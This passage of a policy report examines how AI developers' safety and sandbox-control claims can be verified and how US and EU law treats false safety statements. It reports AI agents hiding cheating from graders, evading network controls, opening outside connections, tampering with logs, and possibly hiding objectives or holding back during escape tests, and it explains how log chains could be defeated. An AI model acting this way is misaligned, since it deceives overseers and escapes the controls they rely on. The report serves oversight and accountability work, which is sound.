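| Duddu and colleagues | Each attempted action and the monitor's decision | Under 1%, on top of the cost of the protected hardware |

These figures come from small experiments. Abdollahi and colleagues had to use a development board that imitates the processor they designed for, because no commercial version existed. Trask and colleagues write that the largest models will need clusters of protected machines, which they have not yet tried. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

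Developers may find it easiest to start with network controls, because only the sandbox and the machine enforcing the policy need protected hardware. The model can run elsewhere, as it did in the Airlock experiments, where the agent used a commercial OpenAI model over an ordinary connection.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights secret, and nobody would have to trust a chip manufacturer.

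Such proofs are still far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needs about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives 150 seconds per token for another system on a model of similar size. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about three and a half days. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at four vendors and found none that offered these proofs as a product.

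A proof covering the whole training process could in principle show that no grader received a model's reasoning. Researchers have built proofs of training for simpler models, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes one for large language models, but the technique is still at the research stage. For now, a developer would do better to attest the program that prepares the graders' inputs.

### Logs that the agent can't change

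Logs are evidence that a control worked throughout a period only if the agent can't edit them. Abdollahi and colleagues note that audits after incidents in 2026 found that some agents had tampered with logs.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points out that NIST already has a general control for protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. NIST's cybersecurity centre has also called for logs that AI agents can't tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

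A common method is to include in each record the hash of the previous record. Changing an old record then breaks the link to the next one. But an agent that controls the whole log could change a record and recalculate every later hash. To prevent this, the logging system has to regularly send its latest hash to a separate service that accepts new entries and never changes old ones. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which checking a log of 80 million events requires only a 3-kilobyte proof.

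Airlock sends both the hashes and the records to an outside ledger. It holds back each new encrypted web connection until the ledger has stored its record, which takes about a quarter of a second. If an agent later took over the machine that enforces the policy, it could tamper undetected only with the last few seconds of other records, such as file accesses, but nobody could trust the entries written after the takeover.

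A ledger on an outside service that the developer controls may protect the records from an agent but not from the developer. An outsider should therefore prefer a ledger that another organisation runs. They should also check that it covers every route out of the sandbox, because even a protected log is incomplete if some traffic bypasses it.

### What behavioural tests can't show

Protected hardware and logs provide evidence about the systems around a model. Statements about the model itself, such as "this model has no hidden objectives", are harder to check. Developers mostly rely on behavioural tests, which judge a model by its outputs. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests can't establish that a hidden property is absent.

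Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model without the objective. An evaluator can't tell from the results which model they have, and more tests of the same kind don't help. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for other claims, such as that a model has a certain ability or that its bias stays within certain limits.

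The argument applies in full only if the model hides the objective perfectly. Suppose an evaluator initially sees a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the model then passes 3,000 independent tests. The evaluator's new estimate depends on how often a model with that objective would fail a test.

| Chance of revealing the objective in each test | Estimated chance of a hidden objective after 3,000 clean tests |
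|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 7.6% |
| 0% | 10% |

Clean test results are therefore good evidence against clumsy concealment but almost no evidence against skilled concealment. Evaluators don't know how well a model can hide an objective, and a more capable model may be better at it. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models could tell tests from real use, which makes skilled concealment more plausible. They are right that behavioural tests can't verify the absence of a hidden objective, but the tests still provide some evidence about it.

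One objection is that regulators already accept statistical evidence for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail much better than they understand how AI models fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions the products face. An aircraft wing also doesn't perform differently when it is being inspected, as an AI model might.

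One proposal is to add evidence from inside the model, for example with a probe, a simple detector that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In one experiment, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. A probe trained on known kinds of deception might also miss a new kind.

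Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could be just as fragile as behavioural evidence. They would require three different kinds of internal evidence to agree, and if this check can't be made reliable, they think governments should ask developers to prove less. They would also revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators were routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

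The argument does not apply to most of the control statements in this report because they concern configuration, such as firewall rules, which have no objectives to hide from an inspector. Seth and Sankarapu similarly distinguish checks on the infrastructure around a model from evidence about the model itself.

| Statement | Does the argument apply? | Evidence that could support the statement |
|---|---|---|
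| "The sandbox could connect only to one package server" | No | An attested policy and a connection test |
| "Graders did not receive the chain of thought" | No | An attested input program and the text each grader received |
| "No agent reached the internet in June" | No | Complete network logs that agents could not change |
| "This model can't break out of our sandbox" | Partly | Escape attempts by the model and by human experts |
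| "This model would not try to leave the sandbox" | Yes | Behavioural tests, which can't settle it |

The claim that a model can't break out of its sandbox depends partly on the model's effort, because the model might deliberately hold back during an escape test. Human experts can attack the same sandbox without that problem, though they may miss a flaw the model would find. A developer could avoid relying on the model's effort by removing the package server and attesting that the sandbox has no outside connection. The sandbox itself could still have flaws, but a hostile model would have far fewer ways out.

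## What the law requires of published safety statements

Developers can mostly decide whether to publish attestations, logs or network settings, but they have less freedom over what they claim. Since January 2026, California has banned developers of the largest models from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's version of the ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union relies mainly on reports that developers send to its regulator. Older laws against misleading consumers and investors can also cover safety claims in any document.

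| Regime | What a developer must publish | Is a false statement itself unlawful? | Who can demand evidence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Yes, unless it was reasonable and in good faith | The Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Yes, with the same exception | The Attorney General, and a new state office that can require further reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
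| EU AI Act | Little about safety, since most documents go to the regulator | Yes, in answers to the regulator's formal requests | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US consumer law | Nothing specific to AI | Yes, if it is likely to mislead consumers | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Varies, and often starts with an order to stop |
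| US securities law | A prospectus, when selling shares to the public | Yes, if it matters to investors | The securities regulator, and investors who sue | Damages and civil penalties |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties.

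A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The definition also requires that the model contribute to the incident in a particular way, such as by helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

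A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators each time it releases a new frontier model. It can publish these in a system card. The required contents don't include network settings, logs or past sandbox failures, so a developer could comply with a card that doesn't say where its agents ran.

The ban on "a materially false or misleading statement" isn't limited to the required documents, so a blog post could violate it. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and its management and, for large developers, statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincere belief isn't enough if nobody made a reasonable effort to check.

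Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also dropped a requirement for outside audits. The new maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The law also bars smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large developers.

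Seth and Sankarapu wrongly list civil penalties among the provisions California gave up when SB 53 replaced an earlier, vetoed bill. SB 53 has a civil penalty, though only the Attorney General can sue for it. Their point about verification is stronger. Of the seven main legal instruments they compare, they rate SB 53 the hardest for independent verifiers to check, because checking its claims about catastrophic risk requires access that those verifiers don't routinely have. A developer can still satisfy the law with its own documents.

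The Attorney General can obtain more information than a reader can. The California Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that the state served the subpoena in late September as part of an investigation it had announced in August. The investigation covers the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 helps such investigations by requiring developers who redact anything to keep the unredacted version for five years. They must also describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can.

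Staff are another source of evidence. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. That list does not include outside evaluators, so a safety researcher who took a concern only to METR, for example, might have no protection under this provision.

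### What counts as a reportable incident

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most categories of incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Even without such harm, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as an incident, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

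The July attack on Hugging Face may not have met this definition. No injuries have been reported, and $1 billion of damage seems very unlikely. OpenAI's agents did hide cheating from graders and get around network controls, but lawyers could dispute whether this was the kind of deception the definition covers and whether the test was designed to elicit it. It would be strange for a law about loss of control to exclude this attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August the company asked the state to toughen the law, which it had once opposed.

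### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the state's law close to California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's ban on false statements and its good-faith exception almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

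New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period can start as soon as they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the internal investigation. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, so a sandbox escape that hurts nobody may go unreported there too.

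The more promising difference is New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could, for instance, ask developers to publish what they learned after a serious incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California gave its own agency no such broad power. The law firm also warns that both states' laws could be prime targets for the federal government, since a presidential order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

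### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes a framework and sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each model it puts on the market. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find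 anyone qualified.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive material. An ordinary reader, unlike the AI Office, therefore can't tell when a developer's system card is more confident than its Model Report. In 2026, METR found a difference of this kind between the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report.

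The Code also defines serious incidents more broadly than the American state laws do. Signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model within five days, even if nobody was hurt. They report disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days and deaths within ten.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, examine a model directly or through independent experts, and impose fines, including on a provider that negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A developer that passed on an outdated description of its sandboxes without checking it could therefore be fined even if everyone involved believed the description. These provisions don't directly penalize publishing the same description in a blog post.

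### Consumer protection

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead, so an honest mistake that qualifies for California's good-faith exception could still be deceptive under federal law.

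On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that agencies use before deciding whether to sue. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency can compare the two sets of documents to see whether the companies' public statements match their internal records. The FTC also planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and that the investigation began in the summer. The demands don't accuse either company of breaking the law or show that either did.

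California went further and sued OpenAI in November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the suit also alleges deceptive statements about safety. If the state has to prove knowledge, OpenAI's incident report will be important evidence because it shows when the early warnings came.

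Private groups are trying a similar approach. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out a case by four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups filed the complaint on 12 November and want to halt further development.

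California's Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs base a claim on the breach of another law. SB 53 reserves its civil penalty for the Attorney General but preserves existing rights and remedies, so a private group could argue that it may seek a court order over a false safety statement if it doesn't ask for the penalty. A plaintiff would usually have to show that it had lost money or property, which would be difficult for one that had only read a system card. New York's legislators ruled out a private right to sue under the RAISE Act itself.

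### Safety statements in a share offering

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. A safety statement carries more legal risk in an offering document than in a system card. Once the offering is approved, people who buy the shares can sue the company if the document contains an untrue statement about something important to investors, or leaves out a fact that makes a statement misleading. They don't have to show that the company knew about the error or omission. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company can't use that defense.

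A general rule against securities fraud covers statements outside the offering document. Investors who sue under it must prove that the company meant to mislead them or was reckless. A system card could be the basis for such a case if investors relied on its claims.

Cautious wording gives only limited protection. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in an offering document can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. "We believe our sandboxes are secure" could therefore be misleading if nobody had tested them. In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. "Our agents may circumvent network controls" could therefore be misleading if the company's agents had already done so.

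The statement still has to matter to investors. A specific claim about isolation might, especially if an escape could lead to lawsuits or stop the company from releasing a model, but a vague claim about taking safety seriously probably doesn't. SB 53 offers investors little help because it doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, soon accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards promised in its framework. The group did not allege that a control had failed.

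OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the model's launch was the first the company treated as "High capability in the Cybersecurity domain" under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". It describes the classification as a precaution, made without definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the watchdog, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

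OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. In the system card, it had said that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. But OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

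Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The critics have the better argument about process. If OpenAI knew that its framework was unclear on such an important condition, it could have amended the framework first. The system card is supposed to show that the company followed the rule, so it is a poor place to settle what the rule means. Outsiders have much less evidence about whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI's indirect tests may have been accurate.

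The good-faith exception might not protect OpenAI. It covers misleading statements, including the phrase "activating the associated safeguards", but not a failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation under SB 53. If the framework required the missing safeguards, OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without them, even if it sincerely believed otherwise. SB 53 has no rule for reading an ambiguous framework, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised. If the company's explanation in the card materially changed the framework, it also had to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

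There has been no public ruling on the allegation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not comment on possible investigations, even to confirm or deny them.

The Midas Project made further allegations against OpenAI in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI replied that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted legal requirements. According to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss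 of control.

This allegation is much easier to check than the first. Anyone can search a system card for a risk tier, but judging whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards requires interpreting the framework's wording and assessing a capability nobody can measure well. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be about whether its published summaries were complete enough.

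### A hypothetical report with a mismatch

Suppose a developer publishes a technical report with a new model. In the infrastructure chapter, the developer states that "all training sandboxes enforce strict network limits", but a later chapter records that agents in several training runs connected to outside addresses. The developer has $2 billion in revenue, trained the model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and sells it in California, New York and the EU.

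California's ban applies only if the sentence is about catastrophic risk or the developer's framework. If the framework lists network limits as protection against a model evading control, the connection is clear. If the sentence appears only in a description of how the software saves money and avoids crashes, the developer can argue that it is unrelated to catastrophic risk. The isolation claims in the ROME paper were largely ordinary engineering descriptions like this. Neither state law would cover a team whose models all stayed below the computing threshold anyway.

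The Attorney General would next have to show that the sentence was materially false or misleading. The developer's best defence is that it disclosed the connections in the same report, so nobody who read the whole report would be deceived. That defence is reasonable if the infrastructure chapter refers to the incident, but much weaker if the incident is in an appendix 150 pages later and the summary repeats only the claim about strict limits.

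Good faith depends largely on what people knew and when.

| What the company knew when it published | Could the good-faith exception apply? |
|---|---|
| Nobody had noticed the connections, and somebody had checked the settings and logs | Probably |
| Nobody had noticed the connections, and nobody had checked | The belief was sincere, but it may not have been reasonable |
| The security team knew, but the writers didn't | Doubtful, because asking the security team is an obvious step |
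| The writers knew | Very unlikely, unless they honestly read "enforce" in a way that allowed for the connections |

In this case, the company can't claim ignorance, because its report records the connections. It might still show that different people wrote the two chapters and that nobody compared them. SB 53 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts within a company, so a court would have to decide whether one employee's honest mistake protects an employer whose other staff knew the statement was wrong. Records of who approved the sentence and what they checked would be useful evidence for either side.

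If the framework promised network limits on every training run, the developer may also have failed to follow it, and good faith would be no defence. The FTC would mainly consider whether customers were likely to see the claim and care about it. A consumer case based on a sentence in an infrastructure chapter would be weak, but much stronger if the sentence were on a sales page. The European Commission could ask for the sandbox settings and logs, and fine the developer if it carelessly repeated the claim in its answer.

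### What an internal training run might escape

Most of these public duties applied because the hypothetical developer released its model, and far fewer apply to a model that never leaves the company. In California, a developer must publish a report only when it deploys a model, and giving a model to an outside party mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment. OpenAI would therefore not have had to publish a report on the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

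SB 53 does cover internal use in other ways. A large developer must explain in its framework how it handles the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But these summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't compare them with what the developer publishes.

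An unfinished model may also not meet the definition of a frontier model. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ calculations, but the model counts as a frontier model only once its training has used that many. An escape early in the run might therefore not involve a "frontier model". This is less likely when a company applies reinforcement learning to a large existing model, because the computing power used for earlier training counts towards the total.

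The EU AI Act generally excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to assess risk throughout a model's life, but a research prototype that never goes on sale could still fall outside these rules. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

A developer that says nothing about an internal run often breaks none of the rules on false statements, but it takes on legal risk if it voluntarily states that its training sandboxes are "strictly isolated". The law could therefore encourage developers to publish vaguer descriptions of their controls, or none. Regulators could reduce that incentive by requiring every large developer to disclose the same basic facts about its internal training, and New York's new office may have the power to do so.

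## What a report must disclose for its control statements to be checked

Regulators would need a list of basic facts before they could require every large developer to disclose the same ones about its controls. Researchers have surveyed what model documents contain and proposed several standards for them. Most of this work concerns the model and its test scores, with much less on the sandboxes, networks and logs around the model.

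### What developers disclose now

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated 100 model cards hosted on Hugging Face. For each of 11 categories, such as training data or safety evaluation, they recorded whether a card gave specific details, only mentioned the subject or left it out. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test scores. The authors write in a chart caption that safety categories "often fall below 50%", but in the text they put safety evaluation at about 65% and bias at about 60%. The only figure they give below 50% is for interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs), at about 20%. The caption may refer to detailed coverage, since many cards mentioned safety without giving details.

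None of the 11 categories covers isolation, network access or logging, so the survey doesn't measure how often developers describe them. In a second part of the study, three language models judged web search results about 50 models against a weighted list of desirable disclosures, and a majority vote settled each score. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%. Developers earn points for disclosing energy use and child-safety tests but not for stating what a sandbox could connect to, so a developer could get full marks without disclosing a sandbox's connections.

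Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for safety keywords. They report that 75.2% had safety-specific fields, and that a model's popularity did not predict how thoroughly its developer documented it. But their keyword counts can be too high because some keywords match unrelated text. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards chemical, biological and nuclear risks, even if the card doesn't mention weapons, and "sandbox environment" would count towards environmental impact.

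Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Two analysts rated most tests independently, all three researchers then settled disagreements, and the companies could comment. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were each met, fully or partly, by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong.

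One of their cases shows how much a setting can matter. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one right answer. The test's creators later recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick every right answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The apparent lack of progress may have come from the easier format. Likewise, "No agent got out of the sandbox" means little to a reader who doesn't know what the sandbox could reach or whether any agent tried to leave.

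Version details can also be missing. *Silent Updates* (2026) presents a scorecard for commercial models that covers whether a provider gives each version a stable name, publishes its changes, and links its safety tests to the version customers use. The scorecard is based on public model lists, current and archived documentation, and the models' own responses, and the study makes no claims about internal infrastructure, which outsiders can't observe.

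Sidhpurwala and colleagues come closest to the subject, writing that most system cards leave out isolation, logging and patch levels (which security fixes the machines have). They give no count, but the GPT-5.6 system card fits their claim, since it didn't cover what the test machines could connect to. None of these studies measured how many reports include their network settings, although a few people could find out by reading 100 reports.

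### What the proposed standards would add

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrongly believed that the statement "Our cybersecurity evaluations ran without internet access" was true of tests a contractor ran for them.

Several groups have proposed standards that could apply to such a sentence. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, address papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out the standard that Reed's team used. Chae and colleagues offer a safety card for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two further proposals concern models that developers use internally: Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, and Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should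 Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

The table assumes that each standard applied to the sentence, which in most cases would mean extending it.

| Proposal | What a reader would learn | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | The model version, and whether the test ran offline | A test of whether "offline" was true |
| McCaslin and colleagues | The model version, and the safeguards active during the test | What the test machine could reach |
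| Chae and colleagues | The model's known failures, and what nobody tested | Anything about the training and testing machines |
| Delaney and colleagues | The model's permissions, the monitoring and any security tests | Small changes in settings between reports |
| Charnock and colleagues | Which safeguards exist and how the developer tested them | The dates and the settings |

Vishwarupe and colleagues list five types of safety claim and the evidence each needs. For a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, the developer would supply the prompts, the judging procedure, the model version and the scoring rules. The other types are claims about reducing harmful output, red-team results, control of the model and overall risk. None of the five concerns infrastructure. A statement about network controls could count as a claim that safeguards are adequate, but only if the paper used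 it to argue that they are adequate or that the model should be released. Wang's team describes ROCK's egress policies as a product feature, so the evidence requirements probably wouldn't apply to its statement.

The same proposal would have a scope statement record whether each test ran offline. That is useful, but in the contractor's tests everyone would have written "offline" in good faith. A completed form can also contain errors. The proposal's own invented example includes the claim that training "reduces" the rate of refusals from 71% to 94%, which is an increase.

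One of STREAM's 28 criteria is that a developer states in advance what result would overturn its conclusion. This criterion would transfer especially well to controls. For a sandbox, the result could be any entry in the network log for an address not on the permitted list. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be relatively simple to extend to other subjects, including cybersecurity.

The safety card is designed for models like ROME, but it mostly covers which earlier models shaped a new one and how well the new one resists misuse. Its best feature is that some of its tick-boxes are for "unknown" or "not tested". When an ordinary report doesn't mention a test, readers can't tell whether the test went well, went badly or never took place. A tick beside "not tested" shows that it never took place.

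The internal-use proposals deal most directly with a developer's own systems. Delaney and colleagues want developers to present the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out. But under their rules, a minor change, such as fixing a bug in a tool, does not by itself require a new report. Such a change could end a sandbox's isolation.

Charnock and colleagues include a question about how the developer has stress-tested its safeguards, but not among the four disclosures they would prioritise. Those four do include the safeguards in place, so a developer that followed only the short list could name its sandbox without revealing whether anyone had tried to break out of it. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, government AI institutes advise evaluators to specify the configuration they tested and report limitations, which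 is sound but very general.

### A minimum disclosure for one control

A developer could make a control statement checkable by filling in eight fields.

| Field | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Exact scope | The control, its purpose, and the models and machines it covered |
| Runs and dates | The first and last day, the number of runs covered and the total number of runs |
| Settings in force | What the sandbox could reach, according to the machines that ran it |
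| Tests | What testers tried, when, how often and with what result |
| Known failures | Each known breach, or a description of the search that found none |
| Exceptions | Any runs, users or addresses that the developer exempted |
| Who checked | The checker's role or organisation, and what they examined |
| Correction history | Each correction, with its date and the old wording |

A report must give the total number of runs, because "the policy covered 400 runs" could describe all of them or a tenth of them. It must also record exceptions, where the developer decided not to apply the control, separately from failures, which the developer didn't intend. Anthropic's vetted users were an exception to its bioweapon classifiers, but the eleven-month gap that nobody noticed was a failure.

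Any field can contain the word "unknown". "None" is acceptable under known failures only with an account of where the developer looked.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that software should generate much of a system card from the actual deployment settings, then sign and date it. This would work well for the settings field because nobody would have to remember whether the template had changed. People would still have to test the control and look for failures.

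A completed disclosure could be as short as this invented one:

> From 3 to 28 March, we ran 412 cybersecurity evaluations of Model A, all in sandboxes whose settings allowed connections only to one package server. We exported the settings from the machines every day. On 2 March, two testers tried 60 ways of reaching other addresses and failed, but they did not attack the package server. Our network logs show one forbidden connection, on 11 March, through a gap that we closed the same day. A contractor ran nine more evaluations, which this statement does not cover. Our internal audit team checked the settings and logs. We have made no corrections.

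This is less impressive than "our evaluations run in a highly isolated environment", but much more useful to a reader. A security specialist would ask about the package server, and a customer would ask about the contractor.

A long report may mention dozens of controls, and eight fields for each would make the important ones hard to find. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research finding that compulsory disclosures often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information, though they expect technical readers to cope better than consumers. A standard could reasonably require all eight fields only for controls that the developer relies on to argue that a model or a test is safe, and let the developer describe other controls with a weaker verb instead.

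### The ROME paper's network statement, rewritten

The entries below come from section 2.3 of the ROME paper, which describes ROCK, and section 3.1.4, which describes the incident. "Unknown" means that the answer is in neither section. The last row also uses the paper's posting dates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact scope | The program Rocklet controls outbound connections, and ROCK applies a network policy to each sandbox, to limit the impact of misbehaving or compromised agents. Models and machines covered: unknown |
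| Runs and dates | Unknown |
| Settings in force | Permitted addresses: unknown. In one mode, a separate relay carries agents' requests to a language model, which may belong to an outside company |
| Tests | Unknown |
| Known failures | Agents in several training runs made connections that set off the cloud firewall's alerts. One agent opened and used a remote-access connection to an outside address. Dates, number of connections and whether ROCK's policies permitted them: unknown |
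| Exceptions | Sandboxes without a network policy: unknown. ROCK can also place several agents in one shared sandbox |
| Who checked | The team compared the firewall's alerts with its training records. Whether anyone checked ROCK's policies: unknown |
| Correction history | The team posted a revised version on 4 January 2026, four days after the first. Changes to this statement: unknown |

Every row contains an "unknown", including the row on who checked the control. The table also includes a route that is easy to miss in the paper. Wang's team describes a relay called ModelProxyService, which intercepts an agent's requests to a language model and forwards them. During training, the requests go to the team's own servers, but in deployment they can go to outside services such as GPT or Gemini. The team also collected examples from Anthropic's Claude. If it collected them through this relay,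 the relay needed a connection to another company, and a policy that blocked all outside traffic would have stopped the work. A reader judging the isolation of these sandboxes would want to know about the relay, even though it may have had nothing to do with the incident.

The team could improve its statement without checking any records: "ROCK can apply a network policy to each sandbox. In several of our training runs, agents made unauthorised connections, including one to an outside address (section 3.1.4)." This wording replaces "enforces" with "can apply" and directs readers of the infrastructure chapter to the section on the unauthorised connections. It would have removed most of the mismatch between the described control and the reported results.

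### Correcting a published statement

Developers already correct their reports, but inconsistently. OpenAI, for example, updated its July post about the Hugging Face attack but not the related claims in its system card.

A useful correction gives the old and new wording, the cause of the error, the date the developer learned of it, and the date the developer published the correction. It should also list other documents that repeat the error. Developers are most likely to leave out the date they learned of the error, because it shows how long they waited to correct it.

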